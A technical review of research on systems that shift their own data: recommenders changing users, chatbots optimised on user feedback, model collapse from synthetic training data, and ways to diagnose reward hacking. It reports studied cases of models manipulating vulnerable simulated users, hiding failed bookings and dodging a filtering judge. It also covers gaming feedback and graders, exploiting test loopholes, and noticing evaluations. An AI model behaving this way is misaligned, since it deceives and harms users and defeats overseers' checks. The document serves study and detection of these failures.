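Some training methods favour a system because of the changes it has caused in its users. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks, for example, can gain by steering users towards more predictable tastes as well as by learning the tastes they already have. Under ordinary retraining, a recommender can change its audience without gaining from the change. Retraining only fits each new model to the latest data, whether or not the models ever stop changing.

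Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term auto-induced distribution shift for the changes that a system's outputs cause in its own data. The shift can change who uses a system, for example when an inflammatory news site loses its moderate readers. It can also change what the same people want or believe, since people find a false story more credible after seeing it once. Some of these shifts are harmless. For example, a good collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who hear it avoid the crash it predicted.

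### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. Training *reveals* the incentive to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to behave that way more often than chance; otherwise the incentive stays *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

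Suppose some readers of a news site are hard to predict. Driving them away would make the recommender more accurate, which gives it an incentive to do so. An algorithm that learns only from the current click can't detect this incentive, but a method that compares several recommenders after a month of use can. Even then, a weak recommender may never learn which articles drive those readers away.

Engineers routinely hide incentives from the models they train. For example, a model would score better if it could fit its test data, so engineers keep those data out of training. Hiding an incentive is dangerous when they don't know they are doing it, because a change of training method can then reveal the incentive to the model even if the loss function stays the same.

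### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests for this. In the first, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended answer is zero for both. But whenever the model predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying in the next round. If both normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first gives an average loss of about 1.25 on that number and none on the second. Each such prediction raises the loss in the current round and lowers it in the next.

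The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. The table gives its reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should defect to maximize the current round's reward. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

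With plain gradient-based training, learners passed both tests almost every time. The team then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The loss and rewards stayed the same, but learners now often failed the tests, especially in large populations with frequent copying.

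One reason is that the outer loop evaluates learners over more than one round. But failures also occurred when it copied learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. In the next round the copy also earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it defected the round before. A round later both defectors earn −0.5, less than the cooperators, and the outer loop starts to replace them.

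Control experiments supported both explanations. An outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval caused failures only when the interval was longer than one round. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in 10 of 30 runs without an outer loop, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

A company can create an outer loop without any special algorithm. If it tests several recommenders for a month each and keeps the one with the most engagement, it may be selecting for recommenders that change users in ways that increase engagement, even if each one learned only from single clicks.

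### Context swapping

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping:

1. Engineers make as many copies of the environment as there are learners, and put one learner in each.
2. Every learner takes one action and receives its reward.
3. Every learner moves to the next copy in a fixed rotation.
4. The outer loop compares the learners before any of them has returned to a copy it has already visited.

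In the game, a learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the extra point now goes to the next learner to arrive. Cooperating therefore helps a rival, so the outer loop stops favouring cooperation. Swapping reduced failures to almost the level of plain training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every round, where cooperation still reached 20%.

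### The simulated news recommender

The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, with more loyal types arriving more often, and the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page. The reader type's loyalty then changes according to its interest in that article type, and that interest always rises. Every recommender therefore causes some shift in its readers, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop increases the shift.

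With 20 recommenders and copying every ten steps, population-based training raised accuracy faster and made both the audience and its interests change faster. Accurate recommenders tend to cause more shift however they are trained, because they keep showing readers their favourite topics. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with population-based training caused less shift than the others below about 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive.

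Context swapping failed here. The copies started with identical readers, but the readers' tastes then changed differently in each copy, so a recommender's best recommendations were wrong for the readers in the next copy it moved to. In the unit tests, by contrast, the same action was best in every copy. Swapping made learning harder when there was no outer loop, and it did not significantly change the shift when there was one.

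Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation and found that swapping could end up increasing the drift in readers' interests. It limited the drift at first by slowing learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate. They also note that recommenders eventually return to audiences they helped to shape, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

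Their own remedy scores a recommender as if readers' interests had developed under some default, such as random recommendations. The recommender then gets no credit for clicks it won by changing those interests, but it can still benefit from earning readers' loyalty. This slowed the drift with little loss of accuracy. It couldn't stop the drift, because removing a system's incentive to change people doesn't prevent it from changing them by accident. The simulated readers come to like whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them.

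### Chatbots trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for related behaviour in language models. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, which is small and old by current standards. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. After each round, training reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth.

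| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

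The model had already had safety training, yet these behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users exploitable. The model could read notes on each user, which described the exploitable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when exploitable users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice. When half the users were exploitable and the notes differed only in hints about a favourite colour, the model still learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue.

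Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harm. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

Filtering worked better, but not reliably. A judge model removed conversations with harmful replies before each round of training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The judge missed much of this even though its input included the failed bookings and its instructions described hiding errors as deception.

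The booking tool in these experiments always failed, and the simulated users gave ratings that a model could exploit. The results show what a model can learn if such users exist, but not how many there are. Most of the learned behaviour also exploited weaknesses the users already had. Only the advice setting came close to Krueger and colleagues' problem, because the model there gained by getting users to do something that improved their later ratings.

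### Later experiments and a live test

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. After one training run on social media posts, Qwen3-8B beat its untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The same training lowered Llama's share from 7.78% to 5.53%, so the harm isn't inevitable. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the simulated audiences were at least somewhat realistic.

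Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised their rate by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

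People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and models trained too heavily on hearts began to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" These models gamed real users' feedback, as did the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but this doesn't show that the chatbot changed what its users want. To find that out, Meta would have to follow the same people for months and compare them with users of a version not trained on hearts.

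### Whose preferences should count

Even if such a study found a change, engineers would still have to decide whether it was bad, since people use tutors and therapists partly in order to change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study which preferences should be used to score a system that can influence them. In one of their examples, a recommender can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants never to see conspiracy videos, but if he became a believer he would want to see them all the time.

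Recommenders usually score each moment by the user's preferences at that moment. Under this rule, Bob's first conspiracy video loses the system 100 points, but each later one earns 100, so converting him produces a net gain from the third video onwards. Scoring every moment by his final preferences is worse, because it ignores his early objection. The argument for using later preferences is that people judge better in hindsight, but it fails if the system has shaped those preferences.

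Scoring a system by people's initial preferences can trap them in those preferences. If Bob were already a believer when the scoring began, the best policy would keep him one and pull him back if he started to have doubts. This scoring can also lead a system to change people, even though it seems to remove any reason to do so. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

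A third option is to penalise the changes a system causes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users. They trained recommenders on engagement plus two other scores for the same content, one based on users' initial preferences and one on the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows all three scores for each recommender.

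| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, but users' initial selves would have valued its choices far more. Some of that improvement is automatic, because training directly rewarded the scores in the last two columns. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by shifting preferences. The main objection is that a penalty treats good and bad changes alike. It would penalize a system for helping a user discover a love of opera. Random recommendations are also a doubtful stand-in for how tastes would develop without the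 system.

Short-sighted objectives reward only the immediate result, which rules out slow campaigns to change someone. (MONA does this too, but adds an overseer's judgment of future effects.) But some harmful influence is rewarded at once. Clickbait wins the next click but loses trust later, and only a longer-term objective would count that loss. Krueger and colleagues' tests also show that a seemingly short-sighted objective may stop being short-sighted once engineers add an outer loop.

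The 2024 paper's own proposal is the most cautious. The system may act only if every version of the person that could arise would find the result at least as good as doing nothing. The two versions of Bob disagree about every conspiracy video, so the system can't show him any. In many realistic cases, the rule would permit no action.

No formula based on these scores can determine whether an influence is acceptable, because welcome and unwelcome changes can produce the same scores. Someone who dreads exercise but would come to love it could have the same scores as Bob. People have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, and the scores can help them decide what to examine. In the simulation, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement of the four but a negative score by users' initial preferences. A gap like that is a good reason to examine how the system affects people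 before deploying it.

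## Generative models trained on their own output

A generative model produces new text, images or records resembling its training data. Its outputs may end up in a later model's training set, so it can change training data more directly than a recommender, which does so by changing its users. Suppose a company trains a model on real documents, generates new documents from it, trains a second model on those, and repeats the process. Each model can fit its own training data well while the series drifts away from the real documents. Researchers call this model collapse. The errors pass into the next model's parameters, unlike errors that build up within one generated answer.

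*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, the models lose rare cases. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

### Why rare cases go first

Suppose one medical record in 1,000 describes a rare disease, and each model generates 1,000 records to train the next. The chance that none of the first model's records describes the disease is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If none does, and the models only reproduce the frequencies in their data, no later record will describe it either. The shares of common diseases also fluctuate, but they take far longer to reach zero.

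Suppose the first model is a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and each later model is a normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood only to 100 new samples from the previous model. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. This is slightly smaller than their average squared distance from the true mean, so each fitted variance is, on average, 99% of the previous model's variance. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

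A model with that variance and an unchanged mean appears better than the first model when each is tested on its own samples, with an average loss of 0.92 nats compared with 1.42. On real measurements, its loss is higher, having risen from 1.42 to 1.78 nats. It also produces a measurement at least three of the original standard deviations from the mean only once in about 1.4 million samples, compared with once in 370 for the first model.

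Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at 1 in every generation. A typical run still collapses because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance, and such losses accumulate.

| Generations | Maximum likelihood: expected | Maximum likelihood: median run | Unbiased: expected | Unbiased: median run |
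|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 100% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 100% | 0.6% |

When the variance estimator is unbiased, a few runs with enormous variances keep the average across runs at 100% of the original variance. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 runs of a close variant in which the mean is known. The variance fell to 5% of the original or less in about 10% of runs after 100 generations and in more than 70% after 500. The largest variance after 500 generations was more than 10,000 times the original. A developer has only one run, so the typical outcome matters more than the average.

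### The language-model experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Training the model further on real articles lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each one, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate another. They ran each experiment five times.

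When each generation trained only on the previous model's output, later models lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" in the paper's words, but still learned part of the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. Over the generations, the generated text contained more sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some errors that the first model would never have made. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalizing repetition made the models perform worse, doubling their perplexity.

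Some of the narrowing may come from generating the text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that settings which favour probable text remove rare cases from the generated data. But every generation took its prompts from real articles, which made the test less severe.

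### Replacing the data or adding to them

Existing internet data remain available after a model is trained, so Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens when each generation of models adds its output to the existing data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they found that the error on real data stops growing, even if nobody can tell which data are real.

The estimated mean shows why. Suppose the variance is fixed at 1 and each generation produces n samples. If every generation replaces the data, it adds a random error with variance 1/n, so after t generations the total is t/n. If the data accumulate, the batch from generation t is only one of t in the pool. Its error counts for 1/t and adds only 1/(t²n). The total is then

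(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/n

which never exceeds π²/6 ÷ n, or about 1.64/n. With 100 samples per generation, the error variance after 100 generations is 1 under replacement and 0.016 under accumulation. The spread of the data survives too. By a formula of Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, the expected variance settles at about 98% of the original. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this sum and extends the result to other kinds of model.

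Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion about mixed data. For a simple linear model with d parameters and n training examples, they showed that

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the noise in the data, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic data differ from real ones. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so improvement eventually stops. If σ² and c² are both 1 and 1% of the data are synthetic, the floor is 0.0001, and it matters only once there are around 10,000 examples per parameter. At 10% synthetic, it matters from about 100.

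The formula applies to any data that differ from the test data, so mislabelled human data would do the same harm. It also assumes that the quality of the synthetic data stays the same as the dataset grows. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on children's stories, synthetic stories slowed improvement. They expected the predicted plateau but did not observe it.

### Eight meanings of collapse

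The two results are compatible, because an error can stop growing without shrinking to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern error on real data, and define collapse as any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. The others define it as lost variety, lost rare cases, blurred categories, invented content or a lower return on extra data. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

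Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the worst predictions depend on replacing all the data, which no leading developer does. They also calculate that if models merely copied frequencies, the expected number of generations before only one item survived would be proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of its variety. For about a quadrillion tokens of public text, that would be trillions of generations.

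This is reassuring only about total collapse. Under the same assumptions, an example that appears once in the data has a 37% chance of disappearing in the next generation, however large the dataset is. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the loss of rare cases is a threat and that nobody knows how fast it will happen.

In a Meta study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters and found that the kind of synthetic data matters. When the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Textbooks written from scratch by a model gave worse results than web pages when they made up all or two-thirds of the training data, but at one-third they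 helped after about 20 billion tokens. Rephrased pages keep much of their human content, which may explain the difference. The study covered a single generation, so it didn't test what happens when models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier ones.

### When real data become a shrinking share

Real data may keep arriving but make up less and less of each new crawl of the web. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, derived the exact condition under which a model of a normal distribution still converges to the truth. In their setup, each round adds a batch of real and generated samples to the pool, and the model treats them all alike. The estimates converge if and only if the new real samples' share of the pool, summed over all rounds, grows without limit.

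If each round adds a batch of the same size to the training pool, the batch in round t makes up about 1/t of the pool. The estimates converge to the true values if the new real data's share of the pool, summed over all rounds, grows without limit. If 1% of every batch is real, that sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no limit, so the estimates converge. They also converge if the real share of each batch falls like 1/ln t. If it falls like 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error remains forever. With no new real data, the error in the mean stays between its starting value and twice that value.

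Dohmatob and colleagues' floor does not apply here because the generated data come from the latest model and improve as it does. But the improvement can be extremely slow. When less than half of each batch is generated, halving the squared error of the mean takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. When 90% is generated, it takes 32 times as much, and at 99%, about a quadrillion times as much.

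Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on a mix of its own pictures and real ones. With any fixed share of real pictures, the generator improved on its starting point, but when the share of generated pictures was high, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. They suspect the simple model and training method caused this.

### Models that learn from one another

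The web contains the output of many models, and developers often train one model on another's answers. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. A source is stable if it never changes, as with real data or a model that is no longer updated. Wu, Zhou and Su call a model collapsed if its error becomes unboundedly worse than if it had been trained on the same amount of real data.

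Three models that train only on one another's output collapse, because they have no link to a stable source and their errors drift without limit. A fourth model that trains on real data plus the output of one of the three also collapses, even if 99% of its data are real, because 1% of an unlimited error is still unlimited. But a model trained entirely on synthetic data does not collapse if all of those data trace back to stable sources.

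In one of Wu and colleagues' networks, several models learn from a frozen teacher and none collapses. If the teacher starts learning from even one of its students, they all collapse. These results apply to endless rounds of training in which every link supplies at least a fixed share of the data, so they don't show how soon a real developer would notice a collapse. They suggest checking where the model that generated a synthetic dataset got its own training data, as well as how large a share of the new training data is synthetic.

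### Remedies and their assumptions

| Remedy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep all earlier data and add to them | The original data were good enough, and developers can afford a growing dataset |
| Add fresh real data each round | New human data exist, and their share doesn't fall too fast |
| Generate a larger batch each generation | Computing is plentiful, and the fitting method has little bias |
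| Verify or filter generated data | The check follows the true objective and covers rare cases |
| Mark or record where data came from | Those who generate data cooperate, and the marks survive editing |

Accumulation is the best supported of these remedies. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it prevents collapse for maximum likelihood under standard assumptions, but also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions and collapse arbitrarily fast. Larger batches help even when each generation replaces the data. Xu and colleagues show that if the batch doubles every generation, the error variance of the estimated mean stays within twice its original value. Somewhat slower growth is also enough, but the batch must grow faster than linearly with the generation number, and faster still if the estimates are biased.

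Provenance marking is most valuable when most new data are synthetic. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, when 90% to 95% of each batch is generated and the pool holds a million samples, keeping only the real samples would cut the squared error in the mean about a thousandfold. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in generated content, can help developers identify generated samples. But Turgeman and Tirer describe reliable detection as an open problem, and anyone running an open model can leave the watermark out. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI companies share information about what their models have produced. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading developers already hold large collections of human text written before chatbots were common, though these can't cover later events.

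### When the filter becomes the target

A filter's score is a proxy for quality, and keeping the highest-scoring outputs optimises that proxy. This is a risk even though filtering seems to avoid the need for provenance, since a good record is useful whoever wrote it. Suppose a filter keeps the higher-scoring half of each generation's output, and the next model reproduces that half exactly. After ten generations the output resembles the top 1 in 1,024 of the first model's, although each round discarded only half. If the filter scores confident prose or bulleted lists slightly too high, ten rounds may make them the model's usual style.

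A filter can also remove variety while working as designed. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider a hospital that keeps the synthetic records most like those of its own patients. They prove that if those patients represent only part of the population, the variance falls to zero even when data accumulate across generations. For example, the half of a normal distribution nearest its mean has only 14% of the original variance. If each generation adds only that half of its output to a pool, and the pool grows by the same amount each time, the pool's variance after 100 generations is about 2% of the original, compared with 98% without the filter.

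The same mathematics applies when people generate several pictures and post their favourite, so web data may already reflect a filter that no developer chose. As a remedy, Qiao and colleagues propose a shared reference that several institutions build without exchanging raw records. In their experiments it reduced the loss of variety, but it can't protect patients whom none of the institutions sees.

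Checks on correctness, such as running a generated program, are harder to satisfy with style alone, but they don't measure variety. A thousand copies of one correct program would all pass. Developers can limit repetition by accepting a fixed number of examples of each kind, but they must know the rare kinds in advance. They can also watch for the warning signs that Xie and Hu list: falling entropy, fewer distinct phrases and worse results on rare cases. Testing rare cases requires real examples that neither the model nor the filter has used.

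## Working out which failure has occurred

When a score rises but the system serves users worse, the score may omit something they care about, the policy may be exploiting the score, or the system may have changed its audience. When a score stops rising, the cause may be poor credit assignment, but a software bug or a policy already near its limit would look the same. These problems need different repairs, and four tests, run roughly in order of effort, can usually distinguish them.

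Suppose the watch-time recommender's average session grew from 30 minutes in January to 36 in June, while complaints also rose. (All figures for the recommender are invented.)

### Compare the score with a trusted measure

Engineers first need a measure of quality that training never uses. The site can ask a random sample of viewers the next day whether the session was time well spent and whether it made them lose sleep. In January, viewers called 60% of sessions time well spent and said that 10% made them lose sleep. If the share called time well spent falls while watch time rises, the likely causes are an exploited proxy and a changed audience. If viewers are as satisfied as before but lose more sleep, the objective omits a goal. If neither survey result nor watch time has changed, the most likely cause is a credit assignment problem.

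*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual training charts, which plot reward and KL divergence, don't show a decline in quality. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes how a model can take a shortcut while writing a plausible solution that hides it.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for passages. The reward summed five terms: overlap with the right answer, a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for excess searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions the model answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training later broke down,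 with the model producing overlong output. It broke down again after Verma doubled the length limit, so length was not the root cause.

The agent had learned to collect the bonus and avoid the penalties without finding the answer. Verma fixed this by multiplying those four terms by a gate, f × sigmoid(f), where f is the overlap with the right answer. The gate is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so the agent still gets some reward for good behaviour when its answer is partly right.

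The trusted measure also needs enough questions. A fall from 26.8% to 19.9% is about 2.6 standard errors if each test has 500 questions, but only 0.7 if each has 36. Verma had been choosing between versions using about 36 questions per dataset, and the best version's score on one dataset dropped from 66.7% to 55.6% when retested on 500. Two 500-question evaluations of that version then gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma leaves the conflict unresolved. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall blamed on reward hacking, so old and new versions should always go through an identical test.

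A bug can produce the same symptom as reward hacking. If the training and testing software format prompts differently, the reward rises while test results fall. According to Verma, a high rate of malformed answers in testing and none in training indicates this bug.

### Separate the model from its data

Next, engineers score the January and June models on logs from both months. This works if the logs include some randomly chosen videos with survey answers. The engineers also try both models briefly on a holdout group, whose recommendations have never depended on the system's predictions. The table shows the share of sessions that viewers would call time well spent.

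| | January logs | June logs | Holdout users in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| January model | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| June model | 48% | 40% | 48% |

The June model is 12 points worse on any data, and the June audience lowers either model's result by 8 points. Since the January model still gets 60% from holdout users, the system probably changed the audience, rather than the season or the news. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish these causes. Each holdout user can be used in only one such test, because taking part exposes them to the system.

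The 8-point fall can be split further. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides a change in average performance into a part due to a different mix of cases and a part due to different outcomes for the same kinds of case. Suppose the January model satisfies stunt fans in 40% of sessions and everyone else in 65%, in both months. If fans grew from 20% to 52% of the audience, the new mix explains the whole fall. The split doesn't show whether the site turned existing viewers into stunt fans or drove other viewers away. Finding that out requires following the same viewers over time. The split also works only for kinds of case that appear in both datasets, as *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) explains.

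Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a fault in the data pipeline can look like a change in the population. For example, if an app update started counting paused minutes, recorded sessions would get longer even though the viewers had not changed.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained language model's answers with the starting model's on the same inputs. If hacking is more common among answers whose reward rose than among all answers, the paper concludes that training created new failures. A stricter test would also check that the starting model's answer was sound.

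### Alter single steps

The third test checks credit assignment. Engineers can't replay a session with a different recommendation, but they can take a random half of sessions and replace the third recommendation with the January model's choice, changing nothing else. Suppose training credited the June model's third choices with 4 more minutes than the January model's. If that credit is right, the replacement should shorten sessions by about 4 minutes. If it shortens them by only 0.3, training credited the wrong step. With 3,200 sessions in each half and a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the difference has a standard error of 0.75 minutes.

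In *InT* (2026), a language model compares its own failed solution with a reference solution and rewrites the faulty step. In the examples shown, continuing from the rewritten step led to correct answers. A correction written with access to the answer may reveal part of it, so a careful test would also rewrite some correct steps as a control.

Engineers can check the credit given to whole answers without rerunning anything. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sorted a student model's answers into ten groups by the credit a teacher gave them, then compared the groups' correctness, length and repetition. The teacher gave high credit to some rare pathological answers, which training then made common. Excluding these answers from training let the run recover.

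Assigning credit for watch time correctly doesn't show that watch time is the right objective. If no replacement helps at any step, the policy may already be near its limit. A flat score may also rise with more training. In Verma's runs, the curves trailed the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps, so Verma checks whether answers in the same group still get different rewards. If the rewards are the same within nearly every group and the held-out score is also flat, more training won't help.

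### Change the grader

Finally, engineers change the score and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose 40% of the June model's recommendations are videos that keep delaying a reveal. The engineers train a copy on a score that doesn't count the minutes viewers spend waiting for the reveal. If the share drops to 16%, the old score was sustaining the behaviour.

Engineers can instead change a language model's beliefs about the grader, as in the promise-keeping test of o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report that the late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

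A preliminary test failed because it didn't set two authorities against each other. The researchers taught a model only that EU law favoured a certain coding style. They had trained this model to please OpenAI's leadership, and it adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law. A model's failure to follow the grader is weaker evidence than its following the grader, because models sometimes recognise the conflict as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that users would prefer.

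### The pattern each failure leaves

The table shows what the recommender's engineers would find in June if only one thing had gone wrong.

| Result | Missing goal | Exploited proxy | Self-caused shift | Poor credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average session (January: 30 minutes) | 36 | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| Time well spent (January: 60%) | 61% | 48% | 52% | 60% |
| Cost sleep (January: 10%) | 19% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
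| Time well spent, June model minus January model, January logs | +1 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Time well spent, regular users minus holdout users, January model | 0 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Minutes lost by replacing the third video (credit: 4) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Delayed-reveal videos before and after the new score | 15%, 14% | 40%, 16% | 15%, 14% | 15%, 15% |

Real systems often have several faults at once, as in the earlier grid, where both the model and the audience had changed. Engineers can also detect a missing goal only if someone measured it. Without the question about sleep, the first column would look like a success, and the engineers would learn of the problem from complaints.

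### Probing for reward hacking before it is common

All these tests detect damage that has already happened. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for an earlier sign, which they call PRIME. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on incomplete tests with three known loopholes. At intervals they showed it a fixed set of cheating programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and why. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which the model's answers scored highly on all three questions.

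The PRIME score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and cheating reached a sustained 25% of attempts about 40 steps later. Among saved versions that cheated in fewer than 5% of attempts, those with high scores cheated in 37% of attempts 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. The 0.35 threshold is only descriptive, and its 40-step lead hasn't yet been tested as an early warning.

At step 180, the researchers gave copies of the model different graders. When they closed two loopholes, cheating moved to the third, which accounted for 85–91% of the remaining cheats. Training on complete tests cut cheating from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score barely changed. When the researchers restored the faulty tests, cheating reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. PRIME therefore seems to measure whether a model knows how to cheat rather than whether it currently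 does. The evidence covers only coding tasks with loopholes the researchers already knew about.

### Faults outside the reward

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid robot and found misleading proxies in four parts of the process. The reward ignored the waist angle, which sat at its 45° limit on every step. The logged results still looked better than the corrected policy's, with falls at 2.8% instead of 5.3%.

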